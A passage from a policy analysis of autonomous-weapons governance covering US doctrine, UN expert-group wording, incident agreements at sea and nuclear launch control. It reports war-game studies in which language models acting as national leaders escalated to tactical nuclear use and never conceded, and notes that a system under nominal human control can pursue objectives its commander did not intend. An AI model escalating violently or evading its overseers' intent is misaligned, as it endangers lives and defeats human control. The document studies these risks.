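| Missile that homes on a ship an officer has chosen | Semi-autonomous; no senior review |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | Autonomous; exempt as local defence against objects |
| Jammer that picks enemy equipment to disrupt without physical or lethal force | Autonomous; exempt |
| Munition that searches alone for radars and destroys them | Autonomous; needs senior review |
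| Sentry gun that selects and shoots people, even under supervision | Autonomous; needs senior review |

The last row shows the directive's largest departure from the ICRC's proposals. The Pentagon does not prohibit weapons that target people, but it excludes them from the exemption for defensive systems.

To pass, a weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. It must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further instructions. Lawyers also review the weapon. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal one.

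The central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States calls "appropriate" a flexible term and argues that less human involvement is sometimes better, as when a machine intercepts a missile faster than a gunner could. It also distinguishes judgment from control, since an operator who reflexively approves each strike controls the weapon but exercises little judgment. The distinction is useful, but the Pentagon still decides how much judgment is enough.

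A policy is also easier to undo than a treaty. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a Pentagon memo on AI in January 2026 "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. The requirement may still stand, because omitting it from a memo does not necessarily cancel the directive that contains it. A rewrite of the directive, ordered in June 2026, could also change its reviews and exemptions.

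A contract dispute in February 2026 had already shown how much the Pentagon relies on the general law. Anthropic, an AI company, refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon then signed a deal with OpenAI, a competitor, which accepted "any lawful use" of its products. Under such a contract, the supplier adds no limits on autonomous weapons beyond the law as the government interprets it.

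### Declarations and summits

The United States has tried to spread its approach through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which it launched in The Hague in February 2023. The declaration sets out ten measures, including legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, training, testing, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It contains no ban and no way to verify compliance. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but Russia, China and India had not.

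Voluntary guidance has the advantage of covering every military use of AI. Breaking Defense reported that the United States worried a treaty on weapons would leave out dangerous algorithms elsewhere. For example, Israel's armed forces used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). If people approve the strikes, the software is not an autonomous weapon, so a treaty limited to such weapons would not apply to it.

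The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. About 60 states endorsed the voluntary documents issued in The Hague in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. China supported the first but not the second. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, and both the United States and China declined. The American refusal is awkward for the voluntary approach because the United States is its leading advocate and was asking for non-binding guidance in Geneva nine months later.

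### Whether autonomy spares civilians

The most attractive argument against new bans is that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian deaths. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the United States told the experts that a principal challenge was gaining humanitarian benefits from the technology. It fears that new restrictions would hold back "smart" weapons and leave armies with "dumb" ones that put civilians at greater risk. Russia also says autonomous weapons can have large humanitarian advantages.

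The American submission offers several examples:

- The Phalanx gun and the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a person could by hand.
- Some homing missiles find their target after launch, which can make them more precise than unguided weapons.
- An American system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. It is not a weapon, but it shows that taking control from a person can sometimes carry out that person's intentions better.

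A frightened soldier may shoot at an approaching car because waiting could be fatal. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that an army can accept losing a robot, so it can programme the robot to wait until the threat is clear. Whether an army would do so depends on how much it values the robot and on what else the car might destroy.

These examples mix precision with the choice of target. A guided bomb that lands within a few metres of the building an officer selected spares the neighbours, and neither of the ICRC's bans would stop an army from using it. Autonomy in choosing targets helps civilians only if the machine chooses better than a person would, or if a person could not choose in time. Missile defence meets the second condition, but it is much less obvious that a munition searching for vehicles in a town meets either.

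Air defence systems have been involved in fatal mistakes, although the United States says that armed forces have used Aegis and Phalanx for decades "without controversy". In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser equipped with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. This case supports the American argument, because Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing while the crew believed it was descending towards them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, however, the machine made the mistake. Patriot batteries misidentified a British and an American aircraft as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

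A few cases cannot show how often such mistakes happen. To show that, armed forces would have to publish how many times a system engaged, how often it hit the wrong target, and how a weapon under closer human control performed in similar conditions. No public dataset allows that comparison.

The risk an autonomous weapon poses to civilians depends as much on where it is used as on its software. Suppose that a munition recognises 90% of military lorries and mistakes 1% of civilian lorries for military ones. If 10 military and 1,000 civilian lorries pass, it will pick out about 9 military and 10 civilian ones, so more than half of its targets will be civilian. In a desert with no civilian traffic, the same munition would pick out no civilian lorries. Armed forces have mostly used autonomy at sea, in air defence and in other places with few civilians, so even a perfect record there would be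 little evidence that it is safe to use in towns.

Drones caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report cited by Mother Jones. The total includes strikes by semi-autonomous drones but does not separate them from those by piloted ones, so it does not show whether autonomy increases or reduces the harm to civilians.

It is also unclear how much combat experience there is to measure. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reported that experts had told DPA, a German news agency, that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. The AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine and Gaza were still under remote human control, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). However, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute pointed to media reports of early use of fully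 autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Many drones there carry software that takes over for the last 500 metres. If the pilot has already chosen the target, the software is only homing in on it, which is little evidence of how well a machine chooses targets.

Both sides are short of evidence. The ICRC warns that the risk of misidentifying wounded or surrendering soldiers is "incredibly high", but this is a judgment about current technology, not a measured error rate. The claim that autonomy spares people is well founded for intercepting missiles but unproven for attacks near civilians. It is therefore a fair reason to exempt missile defence from restrictions, but a poor basis for telling states that restrictions would lead to civilian deaths.

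### Whether general rules are enough

Both sides accept that people, not weapons, must obey the law. The expert group agreed on this in 2019, and the United States relies on it to explain why a munition need not be able to judge proportionality itself. The two sides disagree about how far the law should specify in advance what a commander may leave to the machine.

A commander might want to send a munition over a town for two hours to look for civilian lorries that the enemy is using to carry ammunition. The Draft Articles would keep the general duties of precaution and proportionality and add questions about the munition's performance, the alternatives and the urgency. The ICRC's proposal to limit targets to military objectives by nature would forbid the mission.

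Defenders of existing law can call the ICRC's answer too rigid. If the only other way to stop the ammunition is to shell the road, forbidding the munition could kill more civilians. A general rule lets the commander choose the less harmful weapon. Treaty supporters can reply that two careful lawyers could follow the Draft Articles and reach opposite conclusions, since the articles set no acceptable error rate and no maximum search time or area. Whoever launches the munition would set these limits alone, and outsiders could dispute them only after people had died.

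The general rules are better suited to judging an attack afterwards than to guiding engineers as they design a weapon. The United States largely concedes this when it says that reaffirming IHL is not enough and that states should explain how each rule applies to autonomous weapons. In September, its delegate said more work was needed on how existing rules apply and on when states should review a weapon again after modifying it. Both sides therefore want more detailed written rules than the Geneva Conventions and their protocols contain, but they disagree about whether those rules should be binding.

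Washington has not always pushed for that detail. Human Rights Watch reported that the United States and Russia insisted on changes that removed predictability and reliability from the September text. Yet the US directive itself requires extensive testing. The guidance also cannot settle a dispute about states' duties if each state reads it as repeating only the duties it already recognises. The ICRC regards precautions in attack as binding on every state, but Turkey, in its statement, refused to acknowledge that the experts' provisions reflect settled customary law.

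Existing law also depends on governments to uphold it. The Trump administration has imposed sweeping sanctions on the International Criminal Court. Just before the conference, Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned against "quoting laws to men with swords", WGCU reported, though he was not speaking about autonomous weapons. Treaty supporters face the same problem, because a government that ignores the old rules may ignore new ones too. A specific rule would at least make violations easier to recognise, because showing that an army built a weapon to hunt people takes less investigation than showing that a strike was disproportionate.

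Voluntary guidance would still be useful alongside a treaty. Test methods and sensors change quickly, and few governments would want to ratify an amendment each time engineers find a better way to measure errors. Switzerland said in September that it wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. A protocol could contain the few prohibitions that states expect to last, while experts could revise the technical advice in a separate document. This would address the United States' complaint about slow updates, but not Russia's objection to new prohibitions or Turkey's objection to any binding instrument.

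## The case for agreements between rivals to prevent accidents and escalation

A third view comes mainly from security scholars, many of them American. They worry less about harm to civilians than about what will happen when rival autonomous weapons meet. Two automated systems could turn an accident into a battle before any leader had heard about it. They therefore want the first agreements to be between the powers that field such weapons, and to govern how the weapons behave near each other.

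These agreements would consist of confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and notifications, and need not ban anything. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes these measures as a Cold War method that has returned because treaties and bans have become politically harder to create.

### How two patrol boats could start a battle

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each send an uncrewed armed boat to patrol a disputed strait. Both navies have tested their boats and given them cautious rules. A's boat must block intruders approaching a reef. If an intruder comes within 300 metres, A's boat must switch on the fire-control radar that aims its gun. B's boat must hold its course in waters B claims, and may fire in self-defence if a fire-control radar tracks it at close range.

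1. B's boat approaches the reef, and A's boat turns to block it.
2. B's boat holds its course, and the distance falls below 300 metres.
3. A's boat switches on its fire-control radar as a warning.
4. B's software classifies the signal as the start of an attack, and B's boat fires.
5. A's boat fires back and alerts A's network. Two armed drones with orders to defend it attack B's boat and the crewed ship that launched it.

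The last three steps could take seconds and may leave sailors dead. Neither boat malfunctioned. They fought because of how their two sets of rules interacted, which neither navy could test because each keeps its rules secret. A frightened crew might have fired too, but a captain can recognise a bluff, radio the other ship or decide not to risk a war over a reef.

A's leaders then learn that B fired first, and B's leaders learn that A took aim. Neither government knows whether the other ordered the attack. If B blames its software, A may see this as an excuse.

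Paul Scharre, a scholar of military technology, calls the danger a "flash war", by analogy with the stock market's flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped push a leading American share index down about 9% within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange's software paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. The exchange could impose that pause on every trader in the contract, but two navies would have to agree on a pause beforehand.

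Uncrewed weapons can also make a crisis calmer. A navy can order an uncrewed boat to retreat, or even to absorb the first shot. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The danger in the strait comes from letting the boats return fire without approval, and from connecting them to other weapons that can do the same.

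### What war games add

No publicly documented battle has started through unintended escalation by autonomous weapons, so much of the evidence comes from war games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes one run by RAND, an American research organisation, in which human players managed a crisis in East Asia between forces with many autonomous systems. Some players gave their weapons more autonomy to signal resolve, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. The signalling is itself worrying, because a threat to let machines act is more convincing when they are harder to call back. But because a game's designers decide how its machines react, it can show how a war might plausibly start, but not how often this would happen.

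More recent studies replace the players with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had three leading models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in seven types of crisis, some with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions that included a ceasefire proposal and, at the top, a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in almost every game. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever gave in. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such tests to decisions about proliferation and arms control.

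These results are a good reason not to rely on a language model's advice in a nuclear crisis. They apply much less to the two patrol boats, whose targeting software does not reason in words about credibility and resolve. The design may also have led the models to treat using nuclear weapons as an ordinary move, because ten of the 30 actions involved them, if only as signals or threats.

A high rate of nuclear use is also hard to interpret without knowing what people would do in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and several older language models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive. Telling a model to simulate pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change its choices, so it was a poor stand-in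 for a particular leader. No real lives were at stake in either the experts' games or the models'.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

Scholars who want rules for autonomous craft usually start from an agreement between the American and Soviet navies. In the 1960s their warships shadowed each other, cut across each other's paths and sometimes collided, while aircraft flew low over the other side's decks. The United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The negotiations then took only two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to naval staffs discussing practical matters away from political attention.

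The agreement, signed in Moscow in May 1972, required the two navies to:

- stay at a safe distance when watching the other side's ships, and keep out of its formations;
- use recognised international signals when manoeuvring close to each other;
- refrain from simulating attacks on the other side's ships and aircraft, for example by aiming guns or missile launchers at them;
- give notice, as a rule three to five days ahead, of planned actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

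It did not limit the number of ships or what they carried. It also set no safe distance in metres, leaving that judgment to the officers on the bridge.

The two navies sent complaints through their attachés in the two capitals and met every year to review the agreement. The first review led to a 1973 protocol in which each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships. The complaints and reviews gave officers a way to deal with a dangerous captain without turning every case into a dispute between governments.

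John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The agreement probably deserves some of the credit, though relations between the two countries had also improved for part of that time. The agreement did not end all harassment. In April 1980 the United States alleged eight violations after sending the USS Harlan County to watch a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022). Rules against accidents also do little to prevent deliberate collisions, such as those in 1988, when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over whether the Americans had a right to be there.

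The 1972 text also defines aircraft as manned and warships as having a crew, which leaves out uncrewed craft. This gap matters more now than it did then. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* points out that this would have broken the agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

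Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed closing this gap with an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 report from the Washington think tank CNAS. They also suggested marking autonomous systems, keeping them out of certain areas and guaranteeing human control of nuclear launches. Several of the 1972 rules have fairly obvious counterparts for autonomous craft, but each counterpart brings a new difficulty.

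| 1972 rule for crews | Possible rule for autonomous craft | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | Program a minimum distance in metres | A rival learns exactly how close it can come |
| Use agreed signals | Mark the craft as autonomous with a light or radio signal | An enemy can single it out and try to deceive it |
| Do not simulate attacks | Do not aim fire-control radar at the other side's craft | Software may mistake an ordinary radar for a hostile one |
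| Give notice of dangerous actions | Announce where autonomous weapons will operate | The notice reveals military plans |
| Discuss incidents every year | Compare data recorded by both craft | The data may reveal how the software works |

The first or third rule could have prevented the fight in the strait, by making the boats turn away or by forbidding the radar warning. If A's boat had been marked as autonomous, B's commanders could have kept their own at a distance, or at least doubted afterwards that A's government had ordered the attack. A hotline would have been too slow to prevent the first exchange of fire, but officers could have used it to stop a second.

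An excluded zone would have kept both boats away from the reef. The US–Soviet *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990) is a precedent of sorts. The two governments signed it in June 1989 and allowed for "special caution areas" in which their forces would take extra care. Zones are easiest to agree on where neither side needs the weapons. In a disputed strait, a government may fear that accepting a line on the map will weaken its claim.

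A less ambitious version would begin with talks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* envisages a forum in which states would share information about the military systems they deploy that use machine learning. The forum would build on existing US–China talks about incidents at sea. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) examines measures for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific and warns that most militaries have little experience operating them.

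The idea remains largely undeveloped. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to test whether an incidents agreement was feasible. After one of the project's workshops, a participant believed that people had spent more hours on such measures for uncrewed systems that day than on all previous days combined.

### What Washington and Beijing have in place

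The United States and China have had an agreement since 1998 to hold military consultations on safety at sea. Their officers met under it in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and reviewed the year's compliance with their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). An agreement on autonomous craft could therefore start as a new item on the agenda of these consultations.

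The two governments promised more in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that they would create a channel for AI-related incidents and sign a memorandum on military crisis communication. The Chinese statement gave few details. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the militaries would sign the memorandum "as soon as possible". A joint working group met in early November, but the two sides were still negotiating on 16 November. The Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about the memorandum's scope, according to Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of South China Morning Post reporting. The summary also cites experts who say the existing channels suit a collision at sea but not a crisis over Taiwan.

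### Nuclear launch

The case for refusing a handoff is clearest for nuclear weapons, because a single mistake could kill millions of people and no one could undo it. Developers also have no record of real nuclear attacks to learn from when deciding what a warning system should recognise. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles.

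Governments have made plans that allow nuclear weapons to be fired without a leader ordering it at the time. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorized some American commanders in advance to use them if an attack cut off communications or left no time to reach him. This practice, called predelegation, passed the decision from one person to other people, who still had to judge whether the conditions applied.

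The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985 and that David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand* (2009). The leadership would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the links to the high command failed, the system would transfer launch authority to a few officers in a deep bunker, who would make the final decision. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles. Soviet planners considered a version without the officers but rejected it.

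The argument for a "dead hand" system is that a leader who knows retaliation is certain can wait to see whether a warning is real, instead of launching at once for fear of losing the chance. In 2019 two American defence writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States needed one of its own. But missile submarines already give a country time to wait, since an attacker is unlikely to destroy them all, and they do so without creating a way for a sensor fault to trigger a launch.

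In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* notes that a Chinese summary made the same point and that it was unclear whether further talks would follow. The statement does not cover software that detects missiles or recommends a response, so a president could still make the final choice in a few minutes based on a machine's mistake.

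The UN General Assembly took up this wider problem in resolution 80/23, which demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. It passed in December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, implies that every other nuclear-armed state, including China, abstained.

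The nuclear powers seem willing to state for themselves that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but not to let the Assembly set terms for their command systems. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of such decisions. India told the UN in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). These votes do not show that the nuclear powers want machines to launch missiles.

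Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Geneva conference. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reported. SI, short for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI. In the same interview, Bessent described an agreement that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

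If a person must be involved in every military decision, an army might have to approve each strike by a Harpy, but if the rule covers only major operations, one officer could order an offensive and leave every target in it to machines. The Chinese account does not settle which version is correct. Xinhua, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", but it did not mention weapons.

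A declaration attributed to Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin after they met the same day had four points, none of them about AI, according to HotNews.ro's Romanian report *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China*. It promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

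### Legitimacy, civilians and crises

Treaty supporters can object that rules for how armed robots pass each other normalize the weapons. Governments that oppose a ban could also cite an incidents agreement as proof that they had dealt with the problem. But the weapons already exist, and the 1972 agreement did not stop Washington and Moscow from negotiating limits on their missiles at the same time. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds that even partly successful agreements can improve stability. An incidents agreement still risks drawing support away from a binding treaty, since the United States opposes one and might welcome a less demanding alternative. The agreement could reduce that risk by stating that it does not make any weapon lawful.

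Such agreements also offer little to most of the people whom autonomous weapons endanger. They would make two powers' forces less likely to attack each other by mistake, but would not protect a town in a war where only one side has the weapons. The 1973 protocol did protect non-military ships, but only from simulated attacks. Defenders can answer that a war between nuclear powers would kill far more civilians than badly aimed munitions do. That is true, but nobody knows how much an incidents agreement would lower the probability of such a war. These agreements make sense alongside rules on targets and human control, but cannot replace them.

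The hardest objection to answer is that governments may abandon the measures in a crisis, just when they need them. War on the Rocks reports that scenario exercises support this concern. The record of the US–China military hotline supports it too. Beijing suspended the hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then House speaker, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it but have used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

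A rule built into a weapon, unlike a hotline, still works when the two governments refuse to speak to each other. If both navies have programmed their boats to turn away at 500 metres, for example, the boats will keep doing so. But either navy could change the software overnight, and unless the other could check, it might find out only at the next encounter.

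## Which weapons the rules would cover

A treaty, a set of voluntary guidelines and an incidents agreement would all have to specify which weapons they apply to. A broad definition includes guns and mines that navies have used for decades, and the governments that own them will resist strict rules. Governments can accept strict rules under a very narrow definition because they own no weapons it covers.

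China proposed an extremely narrow definition in 2018. It told the expert group that a lethal autonomous weapon has five characteristics: it is lethal, works without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, as it did that April, without giving up much.

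British military doctrine used a different but equally strict definition in 2017, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand a commander's higher-level intent. The Pentagon's definition is far wider, requiring only that an activated weapon can select and engage targets by itself. A Harpy is autonomous by the Pentagon's definition but not by the Chinese or British ones.

*International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) still listed the definition of these weapons among the main disagreements. Governments had moved closer together by the expert group's last session, which opened on 31 August 2026. Italy's delegate described a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript of the opening debate. France used much the same test and excluded weapons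 that automate only part of the process. Chile stressed that a weapon need not contain artificial intelligence to qualify. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a common text at the end of that week, AFP reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

Diplomats call the result a "characterization", and Pakistan's delegate pointed out that it neither prohibits nor permits anything. A ship's gun can fit the characterization and still be lawful. Governments dispute the wording because the provisions on testing, legal review and human control apply to whatever it covers, and later negotiators could add bans. India also worried about civilian research, because the paragraph mentions "technological components", many of which have more peaceful uses than military ones.

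### From "and/or" to "is capable of"

The chair's draft of November 2024 described a weapon that could "identify and/or select, and engage" a target without human intervention. A later version dropped "identify". The December 2025 draft restored it, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). That draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covered any weapon that could "identify, select, and engage a target" by itself.

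Suppose an officer watching a video feed marks five vehicles as enemy tanks, then releases a munition that picks which of the five to hit. The officer has identified the targets, and the munition selects and engages one. The November 2024 wording covers this munition because it required a weapon to either identify or select a target, and to engage it. The December 2025 wording, read literally, excludes it because the weapon must do all three. The change matters little for most weapons, since software that selects a tank has usually just identified it as one.

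The December draft also described the weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. Acheson notes that "functionally" was new. The word helps to cover a system whose parts are in different places, such as a drone that finds a target, a computer in a lorry that selects it and a launcher several kilometres away. Without it, a government could claim that no single machine performed all three functions. Russia opposes new restrictions but wanted the characterization to cover such dispersed systems. The United States disliked the phrase and suggested "whose integrated functions enable the system" instead, to make clear that the system as a whole, rather than each component, performs the three functions. The chair thought the delegations all wanted the same result.

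The chair left the characterization, by then paragraph 25 of the draft report, until the end. On 3 September he asked delegates not to discuss it because he was "still doing some thinking", a United Nations (2026) transcript shows. The next day, hours before the group adopted its final report (listed by UNODA as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3), he put the paragraph on a screen and recorded how the group understood it. The paragraph now said "is capable of" instead of "can". The two mean the same in ordinary English, so his explanation matters more than the new wording.

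Two other changes since December had more effect. The December draft provided only that a weapon still qualified if an operator had set the parameters of its targets. By the final session, the paragraph also excluded a weapon when the people responsible for an attack had determined the specific target or group of targets, which narrows the characterization. The other change could broaden it. The December draft had allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" in future, and delegates now also spoke of possible inclusions.

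### Capability, purpose and use

The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing," not the purpose it was designed for or its primary function. According to the United Nations transcript, the group had considered proposals to base the characterization on those criteria but had not adopted them.

China had wanted to describe these weapons as "designed to be used to kill people". India also preferred "designed to", though it did not insist. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons uses similar wording, covering only munitions "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people. A white phosphorus shell designed to make smoke therefore falls outside the protocol, although it can cause severe burns. India's delegate acknowledged that this wording had caused disputes but argued that "designed to", without "primarily", was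 different. Switzerland replied that any such phrase would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose. This objection is strong because a system's manufacturer usually states its purpose.

A capability test has drawbacks too. It would cover weapons that armies never use autonomously. The Super aEgis II, the South Korean sentry gun, would qualify even if its owners only ever fired it on an operator's command. A drone that an army bought for its camera and remote control might fall under the rules because of a setting the army never used. It is also unclear whether a weapon counts as capable of autonomy if its maker has disabled its autonomous mode but could restore it with a software update.

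The exclusion for targets that people have determined fits awkwardly with this test of a weapon's capability, because who chooses the target can change from one attack to the next. In the morning a drone could attack a target its pilot chose, and in the afternoon it could select its own. The sensible way to reconcile the two is to treat the drone as an autonomous weapon in testing and legal review, but to apply the rules on autonomous use only to the afternoon attack. The chair did not spell this out, and a government that wanted to avoid testing requirements could argue that a drone whose pilots always choose its targets never counts as an autonomous weapon.

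### A target, or a kind of target

The most consequential argument was over how much a person must choose for an attack to fall outside the rules. An officer who picks out one tank for a missile to hit has chosen the target, but if an officer loads a library of radar signals into a Harpy drone and releases it, the machine selects the target. The draft addressed both cases by providing that a weapon was not exempt just because someone had designed, programmed or otherwise determined "a set of potential targets".

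The exclusion for a "specific group of targets" caused trouble because the phrase could mean ten tanks that an officer has seen parked in a wood or every tank in a province. The ICRC warned that governments might read it to cover "tanks in general". Pakistan argued that armed forces usually define groups by their characteristics, so if such a group counted as specific, the exclusion would leave the characterization covering very little. As an example of a weapon that the characterization must cover, Pakistan described a munition sent against a category of objects across a wide area for a long time, choosing its own engagements.

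The ICRC proposed changing the word order to "group of specific targets", so that people would have to pick each target even when several stood together. Brazil and Switzerland agreed, but Russia refused. The chair thought the new order would make "group" pointless, since every member would already be an individual target.

He kept his wording but recorded an interpretation of it close to what the ICRC and Pakistan wanted. A group is specific only if the people behind the attack picked it out themselves, as when they have spotted "a particular formation". A category or class does not count if the system chooses what to strike within it. The exclusion therefore covers the ten tanks in the wood but not the tanks of the province.

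This is a gain for supporters of broad rules, but a less secure one than a change to the text would be. Governments interpreting a treaty start from its wording and can consult the drafting record if that wording is unclear, but paragraph 25 isn't yet part of any treaty. Turkey said the paragraph was merely descriptive and did not prejudge future understandings.

Brazil was also concerned about how long a weapon might search for its target. It accepted that the exclusion should cover ordinary fire-and-forget missiles, which fly only briefly after someone has chosen a target. But a munition assigned to a specific target might search for it for hours or days, and tanks that an officer saw at dawn may be beside a hospital by evening. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if people also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement", and Switzerland supported this. The chair's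 recorded explanation sets no time limit, so under it a weapon that searches at length for a chosen target could fall outside the characterization even though the commander knows little about when or in what circumstances it will strike.

### What "lethal" adds

"Lethal" has been in the title of the talks since 2014, and delegations have never agreed on what it means. Russia wanted the characterization to specify that the weapon engages a target by killing a person. Its delegate argued that the text would otherwise include attacks that damage only infrastructure, which are beyond the group's mandate. The United States and India preferred the phrase "with lethal force".

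France replied that humanitarian law contains no definition of lethality and that negotiators should not write one. Stop Killer Robots would remove "lethal" from the name. The drafts compromised by stating that a weapon qualifies even if it can be used only to damage objects or cause injury.

Russia's version would be difficult to apply. Whether a Harpy kills anyone depends on whether the radar has a crew at that moment, which neither the munition's designer nor the officer who launches it may know. The same model would therefore count as a lethal autonomous weapon only some of the time. China's version avoids this uncertainty but excludes far more weapons. It would cover only those designed to kill people, and the Harpy is designed to destroy radars and the Phalanx gun to destroy missiles. The rules would then apply mainly to weapons that hunt people, the ones the ICRC wants to ban.

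The chair said that "is capable of" applies to everything after it, including the manner of engagement. On that reading, a munition that can kill qualifies even when its target is an unoccupied radar.

### How much human input takes a weapon outside

Every weapon involves some human input, because somebody builds it, programs it and deploys it. India's delegate made a useful distinction between nominal input, which leaves the weapon autonomous, and input that effectively removes its autonomy. Programming a target profile is nominal input, while choosing a particular target removes the autonomy that concerns the experts.

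China asked the group to delete the sentence about programming because it found the wording vague enough to cover ordinary missiles. The worry was understandable, since a modern missile contains a great deal of target data. But without that sentence, the maker of a Harpy could argue that people had already intervened by storing the list of radars. The separate exclusion for a chosen target resolves China's worry for most missiles, and the chair warned that removing either the sentence or the exclusion would "tear apart the text".

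South Africa proposed a different change, under which the rules would cover a weapon only if it could "positively identify" a target. It hoped to introduce certainty and reliability, and to help with accountability later in the text. But in a paragraph that defines scope, the word "positively" could let a crude weapon escape rules that a more accurate one had to follow. A weapon that often confuses buses with tanks might not positively identify anything, so the rules wouldn't cover it. Reliability should instead be a requirement for weapons that the rules already cover.

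It is harder to say whether the rules would cover a weapon whose operator approves every strike but hardly looks at it. Read literally, they would not, because the operator has formally intervened. INHR, an organisation that runs expert dialogues on military AI, told the group that a system can remain nominally under human control while pursuing objectives in ways its commander did not intend. The chair's reading requires personnel to have determined the target themselves, and it is open to dispute whether someone who accepts a machine's suggestion in a few seconds has done that.

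### Whether to exempt missile defences

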